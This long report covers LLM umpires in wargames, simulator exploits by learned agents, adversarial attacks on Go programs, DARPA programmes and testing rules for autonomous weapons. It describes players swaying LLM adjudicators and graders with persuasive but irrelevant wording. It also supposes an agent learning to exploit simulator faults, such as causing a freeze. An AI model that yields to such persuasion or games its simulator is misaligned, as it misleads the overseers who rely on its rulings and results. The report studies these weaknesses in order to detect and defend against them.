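*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which a language model can act as the control group. The system keeps the game's history as an ordered list of text entries. On each move, the model receives the history and the players' responses and writes what happens next, and the system adds that text to the history for the next move. To hide information, the system can give each player a separate, incomplete history. The model can also introduce events that no player ordered, such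 as a riot.

Using a language model as umpire lets a game include blockades, rumours and other moves that the rulebook doesn't cover. But the model does not calculate whether a missile can reach its target unless the designers connect it to a tool that does. It also treats a mistaken ruling as fact in every later ruling. And because models usually generate text partly at random, the same order can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

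Epstein measured this variation on 378 actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. Players stated their odds of success, the umpire turned the odds into a target number, and a twenty-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the umpire. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled 10. The written rule set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll for the player's arguments, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

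Epstein then ran the same models again on the same actions. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed:

| Model | Adjusts the rule's target | Sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed rulings only about three percentage points more often than a rerun did, so the method of adjudication mattered more than the choice of model. Epstein did not test human umpires, who may be no more consistent, or check which rulings were correct.

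The consistent method had its own weakness because the written rule based the target on the odds the player claimed. A player who claimed 95% instead of 60% would have lowered the target from 9 to 2. Gemini left the rule's target unchanged in 93% of its rulings, so it might well have accepted such a claim. When the models set their own targets, they followed the players' claims much less closely. The players' moves came from a script, so nobody tried this exploit. Designers can prevent it by taking the odds from data instead of from the player, as rigid adjudication normally does.

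Overall success rates can hide changes in individual rulings. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rule's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out. Changes in rulings affected the exercise's conclusions differently, depending on how many rulings each conclusion was based on. One finding was based on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time a model ran again. Another was based on 190 rulings and held in at least eight of the nine games under every umpire.

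### Persuasive wording

*Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of AI in wargames by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, notes that players in open-ended games may argue with the umpire about what their moves achieve. A good umpire should respond to a good argument, but players can exploit this by using wording that gets them a better ruling without improving the plan. Such wording would have no effect on an enemy's radar, for example.

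*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2026) tested 22 language models as umpires of a role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a dice roll, and experienced human players had checked the correct answers. On average, the models were wrong in 3.6% of cases when the player simply described the action, 6.8% when the player downplayed the risk, and 9.6% when the player claimed expertise. The error rate rose to 17% when the player gave a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as that a wall must be easy to climb because its bricks have rough edges. A player in a naval wargame might similarly write that radar cannot detect the boats because the swell hides their wakes.

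Nearly all the errors helped the player. The models waived a necessary roll in 9.3% of cases and demanded an unnecessary one in fewer than 0.1%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often than the older GPT-5, though GPT-5.5 improved on both. The best of the 22 models was wrong in 2.5% of cases and the worst in 18%, so a designer should test a model before using it.

Studies outside gaming found similar weaknesses. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 models tested often gave inflated scores to incorrect maths solutions that contained persuasive language. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), models judged legal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judging model. Some of this advantage is legitimate, since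 better arguments should win more often. But in a follow-up test, reversing the order of the two sides changed between 11% and 58% of the results, although the order has no legal importance. An umpire who gives a model Red's orders before Blue's should therefore also try the reverse order.

### What human review adds

A human umpire can notice that a ruling contradicts the map, may know facts that the model never received, and can explain the decision to the players. How much this improves the rulings is not yet known. Epstein plans a blind human check of 40 rulings but has not yet done it. If Compton and colleagues are right that people tend to accept a machine's answer, a reviewer who reads the model's ruling first may simply approve it. Reviewers should therefore write their own rulings on a sample of moves before they see the model's.

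Reviewers also need a way to choose which rulings to examine. The models' confidence is a poor guide. In Epstein's panel, none of 1,511 individual rulings had a confidence below 0.56, and disagreement among the four models did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rule's. Running the model twice and checking the outcomes that change works better. On Epstein's 378 actions, the reruns changed about 11 to 23 outcomes when the model started from the rule and 51 to 60 when it ruled freely, few enough for a person to check.

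Epstein also recommends that ordinary software check everything it can, such as whether a player kept a commitment or had the necessary resources. If the language model then decides 15% of the total score, replacing the model can change that score by at most 15%.

A second run will not reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as accepting confident but irrelevant reasons. To find such errors, a reviewer can restate the order in plain words, keeping the forces, place and time but removing the player's claims about success, and check whether the ruling changes. Chen and colleagues did not test this as a remedy, but the gap they found between 17% and 3.6% suggests that it would catch many of the errors.

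## How to test whether a tactic depends on a simulator error

An umpire often has less than an hour to decide whether a surprising win came from an exploit, but an analyst who studies the game afterwards has time to run experiments. The analyst can use six tests, ranging from watching a recording, which may take an afternoon, to a live trial, which may take months to arrange. A tactic passes a test if it keeps its advantage and fails otherwise, but neither result is conclusive by itself.

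### Watch replays with experts

People who know the equipment watch recorded games and try to explain each win without mentioning the simulator. "The boats came from three directions and the crews could not engage them all" is such an explanation, but "the boats always start just after a detection check" relies on how the simulator works. The tactic fails the test if the experts see something impossible, such as the armoured vehicles that crossed impassable terrain in the US Army's experiments. If it passes, the experts have a plausible explanation, but a replay cannot show that the explanation is correct.

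Experts can also reject a sound tactic because it is unfamiliar, as the umpire at the Midway games apparently did. They should therefore write down which rule or number they suspect, so someone can change it in a later test.

Training produces far more games than anyone can watch. Kitware's *MIXTAPE* describes a tool that replays episodes beside charts of where the reward came from, which would quickly expose an agent that gets most of its reward from holding a town. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained models to predict the winner of simulated two-against-two air combat between agents from DARPA's AIR programme, and the best model was right 91.7% of the time. An analyst could start with the fights that such a model gets wrong, since something unusual may have decided them. However, a model trained on many games with the same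 exploit will learn to predict their outcomes correctly, so this method may miss the most successful exploits.

### Change the rule the tactic seems to use

Suppose the experts suspect that Red's attack in the invented strait depends on the five-minute gap between detection checks. Engineers make the simulator check every second, change nothing else and replay the attack many times. If the boats now sink one warship on average instead of six, about five of the sinkings depended on the gap. If the boats still sink six, the attack does not depend on the gap, though it may depend on some other error.

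A learned policy may also do worse because the new rule creates situations it never met in training. To check for this, the analyst can play an ordinary tactic under both rules. If the ordinary tactic does equally well under both, the change probably removed something that only the suspect tactic used. As with the partial recount of ship losses in 2002, the test can mislead when either of two errors is enough to win, because the suspect tactic can still win after one of them is corrected.

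The board game Go provides a real example. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. That version still plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

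The attacker won because of how the game was scored. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them before counting. But under the computer rules that KataGo used, they stopped KataGo from scoring the area. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead.

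Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The trick stopped working, and the patched program remained about as strong as the original. But a new attacker trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% when it searched deeply enough to play much better than any human. The rule change confirmed why the first attacker had won, but it did not show that KataGo could resist other attacks.

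### Vary the uncertain numbers

Analysts rarely know a missile's range or a radar's reliability exactly, so they can replay the tactic with each uncertain number set to different values that engineers consider plausible. If the tactic keeps winning, its advantage does not depend on the exact values in the simulator. If it stops winning when a number changes, analysts know to measure that number, but the simulator's value may still be right, because sound tactics can also depend on exact numbers. For example, a ship whose missiles reach 5% farther than the enemy's has a real advantage, but it would lose that advantage if its missiles' range were 10% shorter.

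Varying one number at a time can miss a tactic that depends on two numbers together. Trying three values for each of twenty numbers would mean testing about 3.5 billion combinations, so analysts usually draw combinations at random. The test also needs sensible ranges for each number, because a narrow range can hide a weakness and a very wide one can make almost any tactic fail.

### Replay the tactic in a second simulator

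One test is to run the tactic in a simulator built by a different team, which is likely to contain different mistakes. If the tactic wins in both simulators, its success probably doesn't depend on a programming error in one of them. If it wins in only one, the simulators differ in something the tactic uses, and either could be right. The policy may also fail because the second simulator formats its data differently, for example by giving positions in different units. Playing ordinary tactics in both simulators should reveal such problems.

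Two simulators may share an error if the teams that built them took the missile's range from the same table or left out the same effect. Separate Go programs have also shared a weakness. The ring attack, which Wang and colleagues developed against KataGo, also worked against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs. KataGo's developer suspected that the cause was a type of neural network these programs had in common. Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore built a strong Go program with a different type of network in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and it had the same weakness. They suspect that the common cause is self-play training, or perhaps deep learning in general. These programs are players rather than simulators, but teams that build simulators also copy one another's methods. An analyst should list the data, code and assumptions that two simulators share before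 counting them as independent.

### An invented example: 90, 55 and 48 wins

Suppose a learned tactic for a Blue squadron wins 90 of 100 games in the simulator where it trained. Analysts then set the range of Blue's missiles at random for each game, within 10% of its listed value, and the tactic wins 55 of 100. In a second simulator it wins 48 of 100. An ordinary tactic wins about half its games in all three tests.

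A confidence interval shows how much of a result could be due to luck. The intervals below use the Clopper–Pearson method, which Tseng and colleagues also use. For 90 wins, the lower end is the true win rate at which 90 or more wins would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 90 or fewer wins would occur only 2.5% of the time.

| Test | Wins | 95% interval | What the result permits |
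|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 90 of 100 | 82–95% | The tactic beats this opponent in this simulator, and not by luck |
| Missile range varied | 55 of 100 | 45–65% | Most of the advantage depends on the listed range |
| Second simulator | 48 of 100 | 38–58% | No clear advantage here, so the simulators disagree about something the tactic uses |

The intervals are valid only if the 90 wins come from new games, not the ones the developer used to choose this tactic from among many. They also account only for chance, not for errors in the simulator.

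The drop from 90 to 55 wins is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is almost certainly real. To find the cause, the analyst can separate the games by missile range. If Blue won 45 of the 50 games in which the missile flew farther than its listed range, but only 10 of the 50 in which it fell short, the tactic needs a missile that reaches its listed range, which test firings can check. If Blue instead won 27 of the longer-range games and 28 of the shorter-range ones, the tactic probably relies on a coincidence in the numbers, such as a range that exactly matches the spacing of the map grid, because a longer range should not hurt Blue.

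The difference between 55% and 48% is too small to interpret. Analysts would need about 800 games in each test to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of seven percentage points. The two poor results may also have the same cause. If the second simulator's missile range is 8% shorter than the first's, testing the tactic there mostly repeats the range test. The analysts should then set both simulators to the same range and play again.

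Together, the three results show that the 90% is not a reliable estimate of the tactic's win rate in a war. They do not prove that the tactic is an exploit, because the listed range may be correct and the second simulator wrong. The conclusion also depends on how often Blue wins with the ordinary tactic. If Blue were heavily outnumbered and won only 20% of its games with the ordinary tactic, 48 wins in the second simulator would be a considerable success.

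### Training across many versions of a simulator

Developers can build this variation into the training, a method called domain randomization:

1. List the uncertain numbers and give each a range of plausible values.
2. Before each episode, draw a value for every number, which creates a new version of the simulator.
3. Let the agent play the episode in that version.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the policy to raise its average reward across the versions, and repeat.

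Varying a simulator parameter between training episodes discourages tactics that work only at one exact value. A policy that works only if a missile's range is exactly 100 kilometres will lose most of its episodes when the range varies between 90 and 110.

An average can still favour an exploit. Suppose an exploit wins every game in 30% of the versions and half the games in the rest, which averages 65%. Training on the average will favour it over a sound tactic that wins 60% of games in every version. Training for the worst version would favour the sound tactic, because the exploit wins only 50% there. But one very unfavourable version can then make the agent too cautious in all the others. Some robotics researchers let a second agent choose the difficulties, for example by pushing the robot or changing the friction of the floor.

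The agent may also work out which version it is in. If engineers vary the gap between detection checks from four to six minutes, every version still has a gap, and an agent with a memory could learn its length from when ships react, then time its attack to fit.

Randomization does not help, however many versions of the simulator it produces, if they all omit the same effect. Suppose that real fishermen would report Red's boats by radio, but no version includes such reports. Red then loses nothing by sailing past fishing vessels, so the agent has no reason to avoid them. Engineers have to think of the effect before they can add it, and experts watching replays are more likely than a training algorithm to notice that it is missing.

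### Train a new opponent against the tactic

In this test, developers freeze the policy and train an opponent solely to beat it. If the opponent succeeds, the tactic has a counter, at least in the simulator. The counter may itself be an exploit, so it should go through the less demanding tests too. If the opponent fails, the tactic may be sound, the training may have been too weak, or the tactic may rely on an error that no move can counter, like the lifeboats in *Traveller* that nobody could hit.

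In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat particular policies for simulated humanoid robots, which had learned simple sports by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of its games. A blocker trained against that particular runner, called an adversarial policy, won 86%, although it trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or failed to advance.

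Gleave and colleagues found the cause of the runner's losses by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of its games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the original losses. The adversary had learned to take particular positions that disrupted the runner's policy.

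Further training protected the runner from that adversary, but a new adversary found a way to win by physical contact. In Go, Tseng and colleagues tested three more ambitious defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, and they built the program with the different type of network. New attackers beat all three:

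| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. Defenders also needed fairly little training to stop any attack they had already met. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players find these no harder to stop than the original. So a policy's success against one trained opponent is little evidence that it will withstand the next.

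A weak attacker can give false confidence. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, warns that when an attacker's reward is the opposite of the robot's, the attacker may stop improving, and the robot then learns to resist only weak attacks. It proposes rewarding the attacker separately for making the robot fail, for example by falling. Analysts should report how long the attacker trained and whether it could beat policies with known weaknesses.

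Wang and colleagues' attacker beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, but it lost to amateurs. It had found a weakness in one opponent without becoming good at Go. Wargamers can check for this by playing a tactic against several opponents, including weak ones. If the tactic beats the strongest script but loses to a beginner, it probably relies on how that script behaves.

Developers can also use such opponents during training. In plain self-play, an agent may cycle through the same strategies, as DeepMind (2019) illustrates with one that switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. For AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind trained a "league" of agents. The main agents tried to beat all the others, while exploiter agents looked for flaws that the main agents then had to correct. AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players on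 the European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. This rank does not show how well AlphaStar would resist an opponent trained for millions of games to beat it, like the one KataGo faced.

Dabholkar, Hare and Mittrick, from Purdue University and the US Army's research laboratories, ran a less severe test on a military command agent. They trained the agent on custom StarCraft II maps with two standard learning algorithms, then let an adversary inject noise and found the agent "highly susceptible" to it. Such noise resembles jamming or false reports more than an enemy's manoeuvres. The result shows that the agent depends on clean information, but it does not show that an enemy could produce the same noise in the field.

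### Try it live

A live trial is the only test that can reveal an effect missing from every simulator. If the tactic fails with real equipment, the analyst still has to find out whether the cause was a simulator error, poor execution or the trial's safety rules. If it succeeds, the result is convincing only for the parts of the trial that were real, which in the X-62A flights included the aircraft's movement but not the missiles.

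Live trials are also few, and three wins in three trials are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true win rate as low as 29%. It is often better to test the one fact the tactic depends on. To judge the boat attack, a navy can send a small boat towards a warship at 40 knots several dozen times and record when the lookouts see it, without staging a mock battle.

Attacks on military AI have had little live testing. In March 2025, DARPA (2025) told companies interested in its SABER programme that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". SABER was meant to test whether a red team that combines physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the AI assesses battlefield systems better than a team without these tools.

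### Gamebreaker

DARPA also tried to automate the search for whatever gives one side an advantage. Its Gamebreaker programme began in May 2020 under Daniel Javorsek, who also ran the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA calls a game balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Commercial designers want balance because it makes games more fun, but military planners look for ways to tip it in their favour.

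DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams, each with two games. Most chose at least one strategy game, such as StarCraft II or Freeciv, and some added a football or motor-racing simulator. Northrop Grumman's team used Command: Modern Operations, the detailed combat simulator that also appeared in the NATO-published study. The second game was meant to show whether a team's method worked beyond the game it was developed for. A Nextgov columnist doubted that the methods would transfer in *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save the Real World* (2020), arguing that strategy games differ too much for one exploit to win them all.

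DARPA's call for proposals, *Gamebreaker*, offered each team up to $1 million for two nine-month phases. Teams first had to measure game balance and find the parameters that affected it most, then predict the effect of changes such as a new weapon. DARPA supplied some of the changes, partly to avoid "trivial or absurd solutions". Teams also had to estimate how much each capability or tactic added to Blue's win rate. All of these are measures of the game, so a large effect could come from either a real military advantage or a fault in the simulator.

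Published results are easy to find for only two of the nine teams. *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning* (Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues, 2021), which Javorsek co-authored, reports the work of BAE Systems, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the company AIMdyn. The team studied a small StarCraft II battle between two kinds of unit, Marines and Roaches. They raised or lowered the health and attack strength of both by up to 50% to create 601 versions, and recorded ten games of each.

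From these 6,010 games the team fitted a model that predicts how the health of each side, divided among 100 areas of the map, changes from one step to the next. The strength of the Marines' attack affected the outcome far more than the other three numbers. The team then used the model to find values that would keep the two sides' remaining health as similar as possible:

| | Original | Rebalanced |
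|---|---|---|
| Marine attack | 7 | 4.39 |
| Roach attack | 21 | 17.23 |
| Marines' wins in ten games | 10 | 2 |
| Average length in steps | 14.5 | 65 |
| Marines' health at the end | 55% | 2% |
| Roaches' health at the end | 3% | 16% |

The rebalanced battles were much closer, but the Roaches won eight out of ten, which is not balanced by DARPA's definition. Avila and colleagues explain that the game has no randomness, so a slight advantage in the starting positions always decides the winner. Ten games are also too few to rule out an equal chance of winning, since two wins in ten give an interval of 3% to 56% for the losing side's win rate.

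The method has a more serious limit for finding exploits. The same trained agents played every version, and the team assumed that the agents remained evenly matched. The experiment therefore measured how changing the numbers affected existing tactics, but it could not reveal new tactics that the changes made possible.

In *Understanding Game Balance in Mosaic Warfare with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a Purdue University team (DeLaurentis, Raz and colleagues, 2020) studied microRTS, a simple strategy game for research. They trained a neural network to predict the winner at each moment of a game, then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Unsurprisingly, the network became more confident that a player would win when that player had more units and more health. The team also changed the features that seemed important, for example by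 moving a player's units closer to the enemy base, and looked at the effect. This step is necessary because a feature can predict victory without causing it.

*Toward Automated Game Balance* (DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the approach efficiently found the causes of imbalance in microRTS and restored balance. *Mission Engineering and Design using Real-Time Strategy Games* (Mall, Dachowicz and colleagues, 2021) applies similar methods to mission planning. A Purdue master's thesis, *Feasibility of Game Theory and Mechanism Design Techniques to Understand Game Balance*, reports that its technique can also create imbalance, though the thesis's connection with Gamebreaker is unclear.

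DARPA lists the programme as complete. Neither team has published evidence that its method worked on the second game, so the columnist's doubt remains unanswered. It is also not publicly known whether Northrop Grumman's AI found anything in Command, the most realistic of the games.

In *Towards Balanced Wargames*, Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026) let attacking and defending strategies evolve together in a simple air defence game. They score each strategy against the whole opposing population, which discourages strategies that beat only one opponent. They also adjust the game until neither side has a lasting advantage. This makes the contest fair, but it may make a wargame less accurate because real forces are seldom evenly matched.

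### COMBAT

DARPA's COMBAT programme addressed predictable opponents in the Army's wargames, where people play Red according to long-established tactics. DARPA's *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics* describes a plan for an AI that would command a simulated Red brigade, adapt to what Blue did and push Blue's players to develop new tactics. *COMBAT* (2023), a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, describes the same aims.

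DARPA lists this programme as complete too, but no paper on its results appears to be public. AIMdyn's *Projects* mentions a COMBAT project called BATTLE BOTS, which developed AI players for games such as StarCraft, but doesn't say how well they played. Public sources therefore don't show whether COMBAT produced a Red force that could adapt to people, or how its developers would have recognised a Red that won through errors in the simulator. Such a Red would challenge Blue's players but could teach them to defend against attacks that no real enemy could make.

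### A fault to repair or a lead to follow

Defense Daily reported a Northrop Grumman statement about its Gamebreaker contract. In it, Iain McNeil, the head of the company that publishes Command, said the AI might identify "loopholes that need assessment" or find strategies for the real world. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair*, Joshua Bernstein of Northrop Grumman said he wanted to tell military planners about the "broken states" the AI found. At first, nobody knows whether the AI has found a loophole, which should go to the engineers, or a real weakness, which should go to the planners.

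If changing a rule removes a tactic's advantage and the old rule is known to be wrong, engineers should repair the simulator. Otherwise the error will affect every later game and every agent trained on it. The exploit may still be a useful lead, because a fault in a simulator can resemble a real one. For example, a simulator that checks the sea only once every five minutes misrepresents human lookouts, but a fleet that relies on a satellite passing overhead at known times has a real gap that an enemy could use. The exploit gives planners a reason to ask what else the fleet checks only at intervals, but it is not evidence that the fleet has this weakness.

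Dismissing a real weakness as a bug can lead to the loss of a fleet, while believing in a false one may waste only money and training time. Even so, planners who received every exploit would soon stop reading, because a strong search can produce hundreds. A better rule is to keep the original recording, repair the simulator and send planners only those findings for which someone can name a real mechanism and a fact to check.

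Repairing the simulator does not help when the fault is in the policy. KataGo failed to recognize the ring even though Go was simulated correctly, and human experts who learned the attack could use it to beat the program in ordinary games.

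## What simulation can show about autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Developers may run a learned policy for such a weapon through millions of simulated engagements but only a few dozen live ones. The simulated engagements count as evidence only if the simulator is accurate in the situations the policy creates.

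### Why developers rely on simulation

A live test needs a range, safety crews, real vehicles and often a target that the weapon destroys. A simulator can repeat an engagement ten thousand times overnight, varying the weather. It can also include situations too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner crossing the line of fire.

Test ranges cannot reproduce some threats. A range may have a few enemy radars or imitations of them, but not a whole air defence network, and if a force switches on its best jammers in the open, foreign satellites can record their signals. The test plan for the F-35 fighter therefore included 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility in Maryland where pilots fly simulated F-35s against modern air defences. Building the simulator and checking it against real flights took years longer than planned. Pilots finished the missions in September 2023, and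 the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

Learned software adds to the problem because small changes in its inputs can change its response. Twenty inputs with ten possible values each have 10^20 combinations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

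### Thirty live trials without a failure

Suppose an autonomous armed boat completes 30 independent live trials without attacking the wrong vessel. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

In other words, a boat that attacks the wrong vessel in almost one trial in ten still has a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 10%. Much lower bounds require many more trials:

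| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in the 30 trials would raise the bound to about 15%. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that the trials fairly represent the conditions of use. Thirty trials on calm days give no bound on the failure rate in rough seas, and strictly speaking, the count restarts after a software update.

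By the same formula, a million simulated trials without a failure give a bound of 0.0003%, but this applies only to failures in the simulator. For the real boat,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + simulator gap,

where the gap is the most by which the simulator could understate this policy's failure rate. More simulated trials reduce the uncertainty in the first term and leave the gap unchanged. Suppose low sun on the water makes the boat's camera mistake a ferry for a target in 8% of real trials, and the simulator leaves out glare. The boat could pass all million simulated trials, and it would have an 8% chance of passing all 30 live ones as well.

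Engineers can learn more from the same 30 live trials by using them to check the simulator. Before each trial, they write down what the simulator predicts, for example that the camera will recognise the ferry at 4 kilometres. If the camera usually needs to be within 2.5 kilometres, the simulator is wrong about the camera even if every trial succeeded. The engineers can also mount the camera on an ordinary boat, record thousands of passing ships cheaply, and use the simulator to work out how the measured errors would affect an engagement. These recordings provide more evidence about the camera, but the engineers would still have to check the steering, the radio link and the behaviour of other vessels.

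Simulated failures are useful even when the simulator is imperfect. Each one gives engineers a specific situation to test at sea, where they can find out whether the fault is in the boat or the simulator.

### Validation and accreditation for a stated use

American practice adds a third check, verification, to validation and accreditation. Verification checks whether a program does what its designers specified. A program can pass verification and still fail validation if its designers specified the wrong missile range.

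Suppose a navy wants to train frigate crews with a model of their ship's radar and defensive missiles. It could proceed as follows:

1. The training staff defines the use: practising the defence of one frigate against up to four low-flying missiles.
2. Before seeing any results, the staff decides how large an error it can accept, such as 10% in the range at which the radar detects a missile.
3. Engineers compare the model's predictions with radar trials and missile firings that they did not use to build it.
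4. An official accredits the model for this use and lists its limits, such as waves no higher than four metres.

A 10% error in detection range hardly affects what a crew learns about teamwork and procedure, but it could decide whether a learned tactic works, as a similar error in missile range did for the invented Blue squadron. The navy would therefore need to validate the frigate model again, with a smaller permitted error, before using it to choose tactics.

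### Why approval for human crews may not cover a learned policy

Suppose a developer uses the accredited frigate model to train a policy for an attacking drone boat. The policy learns to approach from directly behind the frigate, inside its wake. The navy measured the frigate's radar performance at several angles but never in the wake, so the model estimates performance there from the nearest measurements. Human crews playing the attacker had never tried this approach, and nobody had noticed the missing data.

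Engineers can look for such gaps by recording the situations the policy brings about and marking those outside the range of the validation data. The time spent in these situations can understate their importance. If the policy spends only 2% of its time in the wake but scores 60% of its hits there, most of its success comes from an unvalidated part of the model. The engineers can then measure the radar's performance in the wake, or keep the policy out of the wake and see how well it performs. After retraining, they have to check again because the policy may have found another gap.

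People also compensate for a simulation's faults. If a ship freezes on the display, an instructor tells the crew to ignore it, and the exercise continues. A learning agent has no instructor, so if frozen ships are easy to hit, it may learn to cause the freeze.

The F-35 simulator raises the same issue. It was validated for missions flown by pilots, who avoid collisions and mostly use tactics they learned in real aircraft. A learned policy might fly the same simulated jet in ways no pilot had tried, so the Air Force could not assume the earlier validation covered it.

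### What the official rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A high win rate against one fixed script would not meet this requirement. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces receive it. The copy of the directive in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires a new review after a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or operating environment.

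The directive lets officials waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, though AGORA lists a legislative measure for notifying Congress of any waiver within 30 days. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining an appropriate level or naming who decides. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits on development.

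Weapons classified as semi-autonomous, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are generally exempt from the senior reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some of these weapons could technically act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. If a commander lifted that restriction in a war, such a weapon could start selecting its own targets with no change to its software. Testers should therefore examine how the weapon would behave in that mode before anyone needs to use it.

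CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December no new version appeared to be public.

A separate rule, Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, which the department reissued in September 2024, requires its organisations to validate and accredit simulation models for their intended uses. The department's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, under realistic conditions, of equipment that includes AI or acts autonomously. In 2025 the department added two guidebooks on testing during development, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems. According to GAO, the department was planning in March 2026 to revise its general policies on weapons testing by the end of the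 year.

Written rules do not guarantee compliance. In October 2026, a GAO report found that Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (reported in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Britain and NATO take a similar approach but leave more of the detail to individual programmes. The UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI, JSP 936 of November 2024, makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the department. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Neither NATO's principles nor the American directive sets a failure rate, so officials have to decide for each weapon how much evidence is enough.

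### A smaller office for operational testing

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions before mass production. The armed services run most of the tests, and DOT&E oversees them independently, so it is well placed to challenge a service that relies on a poor simulator.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 people to 46, according to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

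GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well.

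Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that one of those fields was electronic warfare. This gap matters for autonomous weapons, which may have to act alone when jamming cuts their radio links. Live tests of electronic warfare are also difficult, so testers have to rely heavily on simulation. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a fielded weapon that had failed because of the cuts.

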